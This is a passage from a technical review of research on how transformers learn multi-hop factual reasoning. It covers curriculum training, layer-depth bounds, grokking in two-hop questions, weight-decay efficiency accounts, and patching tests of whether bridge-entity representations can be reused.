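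Yao and colleagues trained their probes only on the finished model. Probes trained at every checkpoint would test more directly whether the first lookup formed early. The maps also cover only one of the three seeds.

### Training in stages

The same circuit can also form in steps. Yao and colleagues used curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easier examples before harder ones. Their curriculum had three stages, and they restarted the learning-rate schedule at each stage while keeping the total at 40,000 steps.

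| Stage | Steps | Questions in the training data | Bridge entities measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 32,000 two-hop | First |
| 2 | 10,000 | The same, plus 100,000 three-hop | Second |
| 3 | 20,000 | The same, plus 100,000 four-hop (×5) | Second and third |

This was enough for 100% accuracy on held-out four-hop questions with all three seeds. A model trained on the same number of four-hop questions alone reached 3.1%. Including the easier questions, the curriculum used 232,000 questions, about a ninth of the two million that the four-hop model needed without it. Yao and colleagues left out test questions that contained one of the shorter training questions, so the model couldn't answer by recalling a memorized two-hop result and continuing from there.

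In the maps for one such model, the first bridge entity's effect appeared in stage 1, the second's in stage 2 and the third's in stage 3. Yao and colleagues take this to mean that each circuit builds on the one before.

However, the stages partly determine that order. A two-hop question has only one bridge entity, so the second and third can't have any effect as bridge entities in stage 1. The third can't have that effect until training adds four-hop questions in stage 3.

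The second lookup also works by the end of stage 1, because two-hop questions need both lookups. In stage 2, the model learns to use Adam as the starting point for a third lookup, and this is when patching Adam's representation begins to affect the answer. The curriculum teaches two lookups in its first stage and one more in each later stage. The curriculum's maps can't show whether the first two lookups formed together.

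They also do not show directly that the later circuits use the earlier ones. Yao and colleagues measured the first bridge entity only in stage 1, and that lookup could have moved to other layers afterwards. Reuse is still the most likely explanation, since it would account for the much smaller number of four-hop questions. Measuring the first hop again in stages 2 and 3 would settle this.

The curriculum model was also trained much more on single facts. Under the same assumption about batches, it went through each profile roughly 160 times in stage 1 alone, compared with about 10 times in the ×100 model's entire training. This might help the first lookup form early, but it can't explain why the curriculum needs so few questions, because the model trained only on 100,000 four-hop questions went through each profile about 200 times and still failed.

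The curriculum result shows that the hops don't have to be learned together. The same architecture can learn part of a chain, use it to answer shorter questions, and extend it later.

### Easier questions without the stages

The curriculum might work because of the extra two-hop and three-hop questions or because of the order in which they arrive. Yao and colleagues separated these possibilities by training models on the same easier questions mixed with the four-hop questions from the beginning. These are the average accuracies on held-out four-hop questions, in per cent:

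| Training | ×1 | ×2 | ×5 | ×10 | ×20 | ×50 | ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hop questions only | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 100 |
| Mixed | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 100 |
| Curriculum | 9.4 | 36.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mixing made almost no difference here. At the ×5 budget, more than half of the questions in the mixture were two-hop or three-hop, so a shortage of easy examples probably doesn't explain why mixing failed. The order seems to matter, although the learning rate restarts may also have contributed.

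Mixing helped more in the smaller population, where it reduced the four-hop requirement from ×20 to ×10. At ×5, accuracy averaged 71% over three seeds with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points, so some runs must have nearly solved the task while at least one mostly failed. This suggests that the mixture was near the point where success depends on the seed.

A mixed run would be a good way to look for the order in which a model naturally learns the hops, because the training schedule would impose no order and two-hop questions would reveal a working first hop before the model could answer four-hop questions. Yao and colleagues mapped only the four-hop-only and curriculum models.

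Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a chain that alternates between k rearrangements given in the input and k hidden ones that the model must learn. They proved that, for a broad class of learning methods often used as a stand-in for gradient descent, training only on full-length chains takes a number of examples or computational steps that grows exponentially with k. Adding shorter chains to the training data makes the growth polynomial.

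In their theory, this holds whether the shorter chains come first or are mixed in from the beginning. Mixing failed in the larger population, but that does not necessarily contradict the theory, because a polynomial requirement can exceed what a 40,000-step run provides. The proof also assumes a simplified transformer without MLPs and training chains that double in length (1, 2, 4 and so on).

The order of training also mattered in a larger experiment. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained model with 0.6 billion parameters, to choose the next step of a proof from facts in the prompt. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a model must look ahead to tell the right choice from a wrong one. With a curriculum, the model reached 98% accuracy on problems with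 lookaheads of up to 256. Without one, it stalled at about 45%, even though its training data included easy problems from the start. Both methods worked for lookaheads of up to 128, but training without the curriculum took 1.25 to 2.27 times as much compute.

The size of the increase at each stage mattered too. When Huang and colleagues raised the maximum lookahead by 64 at a time, training stalled at 128, but with increases of 8 or 16 it reached 256. They also increased the number of invented terms from stage to stage, which accounts for some of the benefit.

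Unlike Yao and colleagues, they found that pretraining helped. The pretrained Qwen3-0.6B needed about 117 times less compute to reach a lookahead of 35 than the same model with random initial parameters. The two results may differ because of where the facts are. A pretrained model has had a lot of practice using information in its prompt, but it has to store invented facts in its parameters from scratch.

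Whether a model learns hops together or in sequence can also depend on the task. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on mixtures of one-hop to four-hop puzzles. In one type of puzzle, each number gives how far to step back through the prompt, and the model learned one hop first, then two, three and four. In the other, each pair of letters points to an earlier pair, and the model learned all four lengths at nearly the same time.

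They attribute the difference to when the necessary attention heads formed. Longer number puzzles need additional heads that count positions, which appeared one after another. The letter puzzles all depend on a head in layer 11, which formed last, so the model couldn't solve letter puzzles of any length until then. They measured accuracy and attention patterns, but not a causal effect for each hop. Still, a single late component could also make the three effects in the four-hop model appear together, even if the model had already learned the earlier lookups.

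### How many layers a chain needs

If each hop has its own layers, longer chains should need deeper models. Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of layers:

$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $p$ the number of bits used to store each number, $d$ the width of the residual stream and $H$ the number of attention heads per layer. The theorem is that for some set of relations, a model with fewer layers can't answer every k-hop question. It assumes that there are at least $k + 2$ entities and that the starting person doesn't affect where the model attends.

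In the proof, Alice knows the relations and Bob knows the starting person. The relation words come first in the question, so Alice can do all the model's calculations for them without knowing the person's name. Bob then handles the last four tokens. For each one, he needs a vector of $pd$ bits from every head in every layer, or $4LpdH$ bits in total.

Those bits must be enough to distinguish all the different functions that a sequence of k relations can produce. Yao and colleagues construct two relations that produce at least $(3/2)^k$ different functions. One relation moves everyone except a fixed "sink" entity one place around a circle. The other sends whoever is in a particular place to the sink and leaves everyone else where they are. It follows that

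$$4LpdH \geq k \log_2 \tfrac{3}{2} > \frac{k}{2}$$

and rearranging gives the bound.

For this model, $d = 768$ and $H = 12$. With 16-bit numbers, the denominator is $8 \times 16 \times 768 \times 12 = 1{,}179{,}648$. The theorem's lower bound for four hops is therefore about 0.0000034 layers, and it doesn't exceed one layer until a chain has more than 1.18 million hops. Counting the 64 numbers each head produces instead of 768 would tighten the bound, but the threshold would still be about 98,000 hops.

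The bound is so weak because it limits only how much information about the relations can reach the last tokens. Identifying one of the 160,000 possible sequences of four relations takes about 17 bits, and a single vector of 768 16-bit numbers holds 12,288 bits. The model needs several layers because it has to perform the lookups one after another, and the theorem doesn't limit how many lookups a layer can perform. The theorem does support claims about extremely long chains. *AgentVidBench* (2026), which introduces a video question-answering benchmark, uses it this way, claiming only that a fixed model fails at a "sufficiently large" number of hops.

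In some tasks, depth can grow more slowly than the number of hops. Wang, Nichani and colleagues construct a transformer that needs only $\log_2 k + 1$ layers for their task when k is a power of two. The first layer finds the single steps, the second combines neighbouring steps into pairs, the third combines pairs into groups of four, and so on. This works because the input lists what each rearrangement does to every element, so the model has a separate position to store each partial result. The same method is much harder to apply to the Jennifer questions because each relation is a single word.

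The experiments with shallow models are better evidence about how many layers are needed here. Yao and colleagues trained models with two to five layers on the smaller population, using budgets that were enough for the 12-layer model.

| Question length | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

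Models needed three layers to reach 90% accuracy on two-hop questions, four layers for three hops and five for four hops. This matches the finished 12-layer model, where each hop seemed to take one or two layers. Yao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and some of the shallow models might have done better with more data or longer training. The two-layer model also reached 25% accuracy on four-hop questions, far above the 2% expected by chance, so it must have found a partial solution that doesn't use one layer per hop.

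Kohli and colleagues later trained ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers using a curriculum, and the deeper models often learned longer chains. Looped transformers with the same effective depth did better. In a looped model, a fact stored once is available in every loop, so the model can use it at any hop.

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, confirmed that these looped models use the result of one lookup in the next. When they replaced the part of an internal state that represented one bridge entity, the later bridge entities and the final answer changed to match. This is stronger evidence for a chain than separate bands of causal effects, but it concerns the order in which finished models compute the hops, not the order in which they learn them.

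The training histories of the looped models suggest that the first few hops are by far the hardest to learn. Kohli and colleagues added longer questions only when a model reached 95% accuracy on held-out questions of the current length. One model took more than 1.3 million steps to reach four hops, then roughly 8,000 or fewer for each further hop up to 19. Kohli and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty is discovering how to combine facts at all, after which the model can reuse the same procedure. An ordinary transformer can't add hops so easily. The four-hop model of Yao and colleagues had to make another 2,000 facts available in higher layers for each additional hop, and even with a curriculum the required budget rose from ×2 for three hops to ×5 for four.

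## Two-hop reasoning long after memorization: the second hop forms late

In the four-hop model of Yao and colleagues, low accuracy before step 17,000 could have hidden the order in which the hops formed. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues did not have this problem. Their model learned its two-hop training questions quickly but took far longer to learn to answer new ones, so they could measure causal effects on questions it got right the whole time. In their survey, Pan and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with first observing this shift from memorization to generalization in multi-hop reasoning.

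### From step 14,000 to step 700,000

Wang and colleagues' dataset has 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts, the same size as the one Ye and colleagues later used. Each entity has 20 relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity. ID facts make up 95% of the total. The model trains on every individual fact, plus a random sample of the two-hop questions that ID facts can form.

Wang and colleagues describe the size of that sample by φ, the ratio of two-hop training questions to ID facts. An ID fact leads to an entity with about 19 ID facts of its own, so there are about 722,000 possible two-hop questions. The main accuracy curve uses φ = 7.2, or 273,600 questions, 38% of the possible total.

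The model is an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained from random initialization. By about step 14,000, it answered over 99% of its training examples correctly, but its accuracy on unseen ID questions had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy kept rising and was almost perfect by roughly step 700,000, about 50 times as many steps. With batches of 512, the model had gone through its training data about 23 times by step 14,000 and more than 1,100 times by step 700,000. On Test-OO, where both facts are OOD, it still scored zero after two million steps.

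### The circuit, state by state

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues patched the states at all three token positions in layers 1 to 7, this time in a model trained with φ = 9.0. They then kept only the strong connections among layers 0, 5 and 8. In their format, the Jennifer question is just "Jennifer, instructor, teacher", and the finished model handles it like this:

| State | What it holds | How it gets there |
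|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, above "instructor" ($r_1$) | Robert | The lower layers look up Jennifer's instructor |
| Layer 5, above "teacher" ($r_2$) | The relation "teacher" | The lower layers carry the word upwards |
| Layer 8, above "teacher" ($r_2$) | Adam | The upper layers combine the two states above and look up Robert's teacher |

The second row shows a delay, because the model reads "teacher" at the start of the forward pass but can't apply it until it has found Robert. After grokking, changing "Jennifer" or "instructor" did not change what the layer-5 state contained at "teacher", the last position. Information about Robert therefore reaches that position only in layers 6 to 8.

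Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in their own eight-layer model by blocking attention between positions, three layers at a time. When they stopped $r_2$ from attending to $r_1$ in layers 6 to 8, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while blocking the same attention in lower layers had almost no effect. On single-fact questions, blocking attention from the relation to the subject hurt accuracy badly in the lower layers but only a little in layers 6 to 8. So the model uses its lower layers to answer "Robert, teacher" directly, and its upper layers when the same fact is the second hop.

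### What changes between checkpoints

Wang and colleagues treated grokking as starting when training accuracy leveled off. From then on, they tracked the circuit on 300 two-hop training questions that the model already answered correctly.

Using the logit lens, Wang and colleagues could read the bridge entity from the layer 5 state at $r_1$ from the start, and this changed little during training. Patching that state rarely changed the answer at first, but its causal effect grew greatly during grokking. The second relation also became easier to read at layer 5 above $r_2$. They concluded that the model at first answered mostly by linking the whole question directly to its answer, and gradually built the second hop in its upper layers.

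Replacing "instructor" with another relation changed the memorized answers, so the model must have been using that word. The weak early effect of the layer-5 state at that word suggests that most of the information the model used from it had already reached the last position in the first five layers. By the end of grokking, this transfer happened in layers 6 to 8 instead.

The training data almost guarantees that Robert appears early. Whenever the model trains on the single fact "Jennifer, instructor, Robert", it has to produce Robert from the state above "instructor", which is the same state it has in the two-hop question. Robert would therefore be readable there even if the model never learned to answer two-hop questions by chaining.

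Another experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which each entity had a two-token name and 40 entities shared each first name, supports this reading. To output a single fact, the model needed only the first name at $r_1$, because it could produce the second name one position later. A linear probe for the second name at $r_1$ improved throughout grokking and eventually became perfect. In that model, part of the first hop's result was still becoming available while the second hop formed.

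Ye and colleagues removed the single facts and trained only on two-hop questions. The model still learned to answer unseen ID questions, but later. Repeating the causal measurements in such a run would show whether the first hop still forms first when the model isn't trained on it separately.

In most later measurements, the bridge is also readable early. Ye and colleagues could read ID bridge entities at layer 5 in 92.1% of cases during the memorization phase. However, Zhang and colleagues found that at step 3,000 the answer already had a substantial probability while the bridge was not yet clearly formed. These results may be compatible because step 3,000 is very early, and because Zhang and colleagues plotted probabilities while Wang and colleagues used ranks. An entity can rank first even when its probability is low.

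### Smooth on average

Wang and colleagues describe the changes in causal strength as "monotone and smooth", whereas Pan and colleagues write that reasoning abilities often appear suddenly. The smoothness partly reflects the measure. Causal strength counts each question as either changed or unchanged, so a smooth average over 300 questions means that different questions switched at different times. We can't tell from the average whether the model learned to use each fact gradually or all at once.

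Some evidence suggests that the second hop forms fact by fact. Ye and colleagues found that the model learned to answer an unseen question earlier when more training questions had used that question's second fact as their second hop. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise describe grokking as adding memorized facts to a path that already works for other facts. However, they studied models that share parameters between layers, and they sometimes saw delayed generalization without the expected circuit.

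All 300 questions came from the training data, so the causal measurements can't show whether the upper layers could already use Robert in a new question at the start of grokking. The accuracy curve suggests they mostly couldn't. Accuracy on unseen questions was 9.2% at step 14,000, and it should have been well above that if the second hop had worked for most ID facts.

### Why training would replace a memorized answer

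Once a model answers every training question correctly, it is not obvious why it should change how it does so. Wang and colleagues took their explanation from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Training with weight decay minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ is the vector of all the model's parameters and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Even at 100% accuracy, the model can lower the first term by giving correct answers larger logits, but this usually takes larger parameters, which raise the second term. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller parameters. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorizing one.

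For this to produce grokking, the model must also learn the generalizing circuit more slowly. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all questions and the other only on training questions. Training adjusted only how strongly each table contributed. Generalization wasn't delayed when both tables could grow equally fast, and the table that was correct on all questions never took over when it was the less efficient one.

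Wang and colleagues estimated efficiency by counting stored items. With φ = 9, a memorizing circuit stores 38,000 single facts and 9 × 38,000 = 342,000 composed answers, or 380,000 items. A generalizing circuit stores the 38,000 facts in the lower layers and at most another 38,000 in the upper layers, or 76,000. (The 2,000 OOD facts add the same amount to both.) With $A$ ID facts, the ratio is

$$\frac{N_{\text{mem}}}{N_{\text{gen}}} \geq \frac{A(1+\varphi)}{2A} = \frac{1+\varphi}{2}$$

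| φ | Two-hop training questions | Share of possible questions | Items stored by memorizing | Maximum stored by chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 28% | 243,200 | 76,000 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 311,600 | 76,000 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 47% | 380,000 | 76,000 |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 66% | 516,800 | 76,000 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 95% | 722,000 | 76,000 |

This count is only a proxy for efficiency as Varma and colleagues define it, and it is biased towards chaining. A generalizing circuit needs an upper-layer copy only of facts that appear as second hops, and each training question has one second hop. The upper copy therefore can't contain more facts than there are training questions, so chaining never requires more items than memorizing, however small φ is. Varma and colleagues expect memorization to be more efficient below some amount of data. If that holds here, it must be because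 of something the count leaves out, such as the circuitry needed to combine facts.

Independent evidence supports the claim that each fact needs two copies. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions about up to 250,000 invented people. Earlier work had found that transformers store at most about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. Johnston and colleagues calculated how much information their models would hold if they stored each fact once, each fact twice, or every two-hop answer separately. Storing each fact twice fitted the 2-bit limit far better than either alternative. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, the results suggested that they stored each fact only once.

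This evidence is indirect and depends on the 2-bit figure being right for these models. The study's own single-fact models reached only about 1.6 bits. Probes also failed to find the bridge entity in the two-hop models, even though the way these models generalized matched the two-copy account. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. Single-fact questions ended with a question mark before the answer, so the model never had to produce the bridge entity at the relation word, whereas Wang and colleagues' format required it to.

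Johnston and colleagues also found that, with suitable datasets, some very small models remained stuck memorizing each two-hop answer separately, even though they would have performed better by combining facts. Efficiency can explain why a model would benefit from switching, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce a circuit that combines facts.

### Changing φ, the dataset and weight decay

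If the efficiency account is right, a higher φ should speed up generalization, and Wang and colleagues found that it did. At φ = 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen ID questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was hardly any grokking.

However, φ affects more than the efficiency of memorizing. It is also the average number of training questions in which each ID fact serves as the second hop, so raising it from 7.2 to 18 gives the upper layers two and a half times as many different examples of each lookup. Ye and colleagues found that the most frequently used second-hop facts become usable first, which suggests that the number of examples matters in its own right. The φ results fit the efficiency account but can't distinguish it from this simpler explanation.

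Next, Wang and colleagues changed the number of entities while keeping φ at 9. The gap between fitting the training questions and answering new ones stayed about the same, measured in passes through the training data. The count predicts this, since $A$ cancels out of the ratio. They argued that earlier explanations based on a critical amount of data, including that of Varma and colleagues, should refer to a critical data distribution instead.

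I think the two accounts disagree less than this suggests. Varma and colleagues consider adding examples to a fixed task, where the generalizing circuit doesn't have to change. Raising φ does this by adding questions about the same facts. But adding entities creates new facts that both circuits must store, so there is no reason for the balance between them to shift.

Stronger weight decay also made generalization faster, and weaker decay made it slower. Pan and colleagues cite similar results from other work, which also found that smaller initial parameters help. The theory again predicts this, but many other explanations of generalization would also predict that penalizing large parameters helps.

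Varma and colleagues tested more distinctive predictions. When they trained grokked networks further on a much smaller dataset, the networks went back to memorizing. Near the critical dataset size, they also saw delayed generalization that stopped partway, in one case at 83% accuracy. The equivalent test here would be to continue training a grokked two-hop model on far fewer two-hop questions. If the efficiency account is correct and φ is low enough, the causal effect of the bridge entity should shrink.

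### Two lookups in the same layers

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare attributes, for example to say whether Jennifer is younger than Lisa. The comparison requires both ages, but neither lookup depends on the result of the other. The dataset had 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and 10% of the 20,000 facts were OOD.

The model again generalized long after fitting its training data, but this time it also succeeded when both facts were out-of-distribution (OOD). In the final circuit, the lower layers retrieve both values in parallel, and layers 5 to 8 compare them. One copy of each fact in the lower layers is enough, so a fact that the model has only seen alone is already stored where the circuit can retrieve it for a comparison.

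The two tasks also differed in timing. In the two-hop task, the bridge entity was readable from the start of grokking, and the second lookup formed later. In the comparison task, both values became readable gradually during grokking, as their effect on the answer grew. Only the set of possible answers (younger, the same age or older) was readable throughout.

The input format probably explains much of this. The model learned single facts in the order "Jennifer, age", but comparisons began "age, Jennifer, Lisa". Training on single facts therefore didn't require the model to retrieve Jennifer's age at the position where comparisons would need it. This is further reason to think the early first hop in the two-hop task depends on how the training examples overlap.

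### Which claims have held up

Ye and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Kohli and colleagues all reproduced the main result in ordinary eight-layer transformers with the same kind of data. Zhang and colleagues trained for 3.5 million steps with batches eight times as large as Wang and colleagues used, for a total of about 14 times as many examples as in Wang and colleagues' longest run. Wang and colleagues had tested OOD facts only in pairs. Later tests with one OOD fact per question showed that models can learn to use that fact as the first hop.

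Wang and colleagues attributed the failure to a lack of training pressure on the upper layers to store a fact that never appears as a second hop. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. They took layer-5 states representing entities and relations, paired them to form the OOD facts, and trained layers 6 to 8 to give the answers. Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO rose substantially, although the training data included no two-hop questions containing OOD facts. In another run, they regularly trained the upper four layers on all the single facts. Accuracy reached nearly 100% on Test-IO but only about 4% on Test-OO, apparently because the extra training interfered with using OOD facts as the first hop.

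A missing second copy of the fact may not be the only reason the model fails on OOD questions. Wang and colleagues reported that layer 5 held the bridge entity for these questions as well. In Kohli and colleagues' model, the bridge entity became readable only from layer 7, which would leave too few layers for a second lookup even if the upper layers had stored the fact. Kohli and colleagues used weight decay a tenth as strong, which might have slowed the change, but the two results haven't been reconciled.

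Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the lack of memory sharing between layers and recommended changing the transformer's design. But Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the standard eight-layer design and changed only the training data. They showed the model each individual fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, as in "placeholder, Robert, advisor". This puts "Robert" and "advisor" in the positions that the bridge entity and the second relation occupy in a two-hop question.

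With 200 entities, 20 relations and φ = 12.6, their model answered every Test-OO question correctly, again after a long delay. It failed when only the OOD facts appeared in the new format, so the ID facts seem to link that format to the two-hop questions. It also failed on both ID and OOD questions when they removed all two-hop training questions. On the original dataset of 2,000 entities, accuracy on Test-OO rose but had not reached 100% when training ended.

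Venuto and Venuto measured accuracy but didn't trace the circuit. Their model may have stored a second copy of the OOD facts in its upper layers, which would fit Wang and colleagues' account, or it may have learned to use the first copy. Applying Zhang and colleagues' attention test to Test-OO questions would help distinguish the two, because a second lookup in the upper layers should fail when $r_2$ can't attend to $r_1$ there.

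## When the bridge entity becomes reusable across questions

Wang et al. could read Robert's name in their model's middle layers when grokking began, but replacing the state that contained it rarely changed the answer until much later. Ye et al. and Zhang et al. tested more directly whether a model can use such a state, by inserting the state for a bridge entity from one question into another and checking whether the model could continue reasoning from it.

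### Moving Robert into another question

Ye and colleagues call their test cross-query semantic patching. They save the state at one layer and position while the model reads a source question $(e_1, r_1, r_2)$, then insert it at the same place in a target question $(e_5, r_6, r_7)$. The target question's normal answer is $r_7(r_6(e_5))$. If the inserted state represents the source's bridge entity, $r_1(e_1)$, and the upper layers can use it, the answer should change to

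$$r_7(r_1(e_1))$$

Suppose the source is "Jennifer, instructor, teacher" and the target is "Gavin, patron, mentor". Jennifer's instructor is Robert, whose mentor is Paul. Gavin's patron is Victor, whose mentor is Nora. If the state above "patron" is replaced with the one above "instructor", the model should answer Paul, and only that answer counts as a success.

This is stricter than measuring a fall in probability, because a damaged model would almost never answer Paul, one of 2,000 entities, by chance. The source's last word, "teacher", doesn't affect the result, because the causal mask hides it from the position above "instructor".

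Ye and colleagues applied the test at every layer and position of their eight-layer model in three phases of training. The model memorizes its training data in the first phase, and its accuracy rises on Test-II in the second and on Test-OI in the third. During memorization, the patches almost never worked at any layer or position. In the two later phases, the patches worked mainly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation. Ye and colleagues used layer 5 at that position as the reference point for the rest of the study.

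### Readable long before it is usable

At that reference point, Ye and colleagues also tested how often they could read the bridge entity from the state. In one test, they applied the logit lens directly. In another, they inserted the state into a random question, let the remaining layers process it and read the result. The table gives success rates in per cent, separately for bridge entities that the model reached through ID facts (Jennifer's instructor) and OOD facts (Lisa's instructor).

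| First fact | Where they read the entity | Memorization | Test-II rising | Test-OI rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Directly at layer 5 | 92.1 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| ID | After the remaining layers | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| OOD | Directly at layer 5 | 67.7 | 81.3 | 99.8 |
| OOD | After the remaining layers | 83.7 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

During memorization, the logit lens could already decode 92.1% of ID bridge entities, but moving the same kind of state into another question almost never produced the right answer. The 97.1% result makes this gap more surprising, because the remaining layers could still turn the moved state for Robert into the word "Robert" but couldn't use it to find Robert's mentor.

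Ye and colleagues conclude that readability doesn't explain when reasoning emerges. That seems right for ID facts, but the case for OOD facts is weaker than they suggest. They see no significant gap between ID and OOD facts while Test-II is rising, but the direct readings differ by 17.5 percentage points, and the OOD figure climbs to 99.8% just as the model learns Test-OI. This slow climb might also explain why Kohli and colleagues could read OOD bridge entities only from layer 7 in their ordinary transformer, since that model may have been at an earlier point in the same change.

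The patches may have failed because the model represents Robert differently depending on how it reached him, so a state from Jennifer's question doesn't work in Gavin's. Or the upper layers may not have learned the second lookup yet, in which case no representation of Robert would work.

### Measuring whether the states agree

To look at the states alone, Ye and colleagues measured how similar they are when different facts lead to the same entity. For a bridge entity $b$, let $I_b$ be the set of layer-5 states that come from ID facts and $O_b$ the set from OOD facts. The average of the ID states is

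$$c_b = \frac{1}{|I_b|} \sum_{h \in I_b} h$$

and the two scores, which they then average over all bridge entities, are

$$\text{ID Cohesion}(b) = \frac{1}{|I_b|} \sum_{h \in I_b} \cos(h, c_b), \qquad \text{OOD Alignment}(b) = \frac{1}{|O_b|} \sum_{h \in O_b} \cos(h, c_b)$$

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. ID Cohesion rose steadily along with accuracy on Test-II. OOD Alignment started to rise later, along with accuracy on Test-OI. A plot for one entity shows the same sequence. Its states are scattered during memorization, then the ID states form a tight cluster, and then the OOD states join it.

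Cohesion and alignment have different baselines. With 38,000 ID facts and 2,000 entities, about 19 ID facts lead to each entity, and cohesion compares each ID state with an average that includes it. Nineteen equally long vectors at right angles to each other would therefore have a cohesion of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or about 0.23, while an OOD state at right angles to all of them would have an alignment of 0. Neither score compares Robert's states with Adam's, so if training moved all the states closer together, both scores would rise without Robert becoming any easier to tell apart from Adam.

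### What the training data has to contain

A model trained without single facts still learns Test-II, but later. According to Ye and colleagues, single facts speed up learning because they share a state with two-hop questions. When the model trains on "Jennifer, instructor" and "Emil, sponsor", it has to produce the word "Robert" from the state each one creates, which limits how different the two states can be. Two-hop training then starts with states that are already partly organized.

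They tested this by removing some ID facts, such as Jennifer's instructor, from the single-fact training data. They kept the two-hop questions that depended on those facts, along with other single facts leading to Robert. The model still learned to answer "Jennifer, instructor", at about the same time as it learned Test-II.

In a related experiment, Ye and colleagues removed all the ID single facts from the training data but kept the two-hop questions and the OOD single facts. Early in training, the model could answer questions about some of the missing ID facts, but it lost this ability while its accuracy on Test-II kept rising. It was therefore using bridge entities that it could no longer give as answers to those questions. The logit lens can miss a first hop that works and can detect one that the model doesn't use, so it is not enough on its own to date the first hop.

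Test-OI turned out to depend on the ID facts too. In a model trained on OOD single facts and two-hop questions, with no ID single facts, accuracy on Test-OI stayed near chance. Ye and colleagues also varied the proportion of ID facts:

| ID / OOD split | ID facts leading to each entity | OOD facts leading to each entity | Learned Test-II | Learned Test-OI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 16 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
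| 50 / 50 | 10 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 30 / 70 | 6 | 14 | Yes | No |

OOD Alignment rose only in the 80/20 run. The proposed explanation is that the large cluster of ID states for Robert gradually draws in the few OOD states that must also produce his name.

They call success on Test-OI "illusory" because no training question required Lisa's instructor as a first hop, and the model benefits from a side effect of other training. That seems too harsh. The model does find Robert from Lisa and then his teacher, as the question requires, and a lot of useful generalization is a side effect of training on something else.

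Single facts in the training data do not help the second hop in the same way. Ye and colleagues found that, with or without them, the model can use a fact as the second hop only if it appeared in that role during training. Robert's single fact shares only the final answer with the second half of Jennifer's question, whereas Jennifer's single fact and her two-hop question share a hidden state at the token "instructor".

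### Three hops, and a larger model

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with three-hop questions, using 1,000 entities, 100 relations and 120,000 training questions. They tested all eight combinations of ID and OOD facts. The model learned only two of them, three ID facts and an OOD fact followed by two ID facts. It failed whenever the second or third fact was OOD.

They used the layer-5 state above the first relation for the first bridge entity, and the layer-6 state above the second relation for the second. In the appendix they describe the cohesion of both as rising together with accuracy, but in the main text they write that cohesion levelled off early while accuracy rose gradually. If the main text is right, the model had consistent states for its bridge entities well before it could use them.

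Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the two-hop data. Its accuracy on Test-II did not follow ID Cohesion closely, and they infer that the states clustered early but the second lookup took longer to learn. Accuracy on Test-OI was unstable, and OOD Alignment rose and fell with it. In the small model, the two halves of the task might have improved at the same time, which would make clustering look more decisive than it was. Ye and colleagues conclude that consistent states are necessary for generalization but not sufficient.

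### Swapping one Robert for another

Zhang and colleagues instead keep the bridge entity the same and test whether the answer also stays the same. They take a training question such as "Jennifer, instructor, teacher", where the bridge entity is Robert and the answer is Adam, and replace the layer-5 state above "instructor" with a state for Robert from a different single fact. That fact can be ID, such as "Emil, sponsor", or OOD, such as "Lisa, instructor". If the model represents Robert consistently, it should still answer Adam.

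The obvious problem is that the model would also answer Adam if it ignored the replaced state, as a model with a memorized answer might. Zhang and colleagues used two controls:

- They put random noise in the same place. Accuracy fell, so the model did need something from that state.
- They also replaced the state above "teacher", using a question with a different answer, such as "Gavin, instructor, teacher" (Liam). This removes any trace of Adam that the lower layers might already have left at the last position.

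Replacing the state above "teacher" as well means the model has to combine Robert with "teacher" to reach Adam, so the test is very similar to cross-query patching.

Early in training, both kinds of swap usually failed. ID swaps began to work as Test-II accuracy rose, and OOD swaps began to work later, as Test-OI accuracy rose. This order matches that of the clustering scores.

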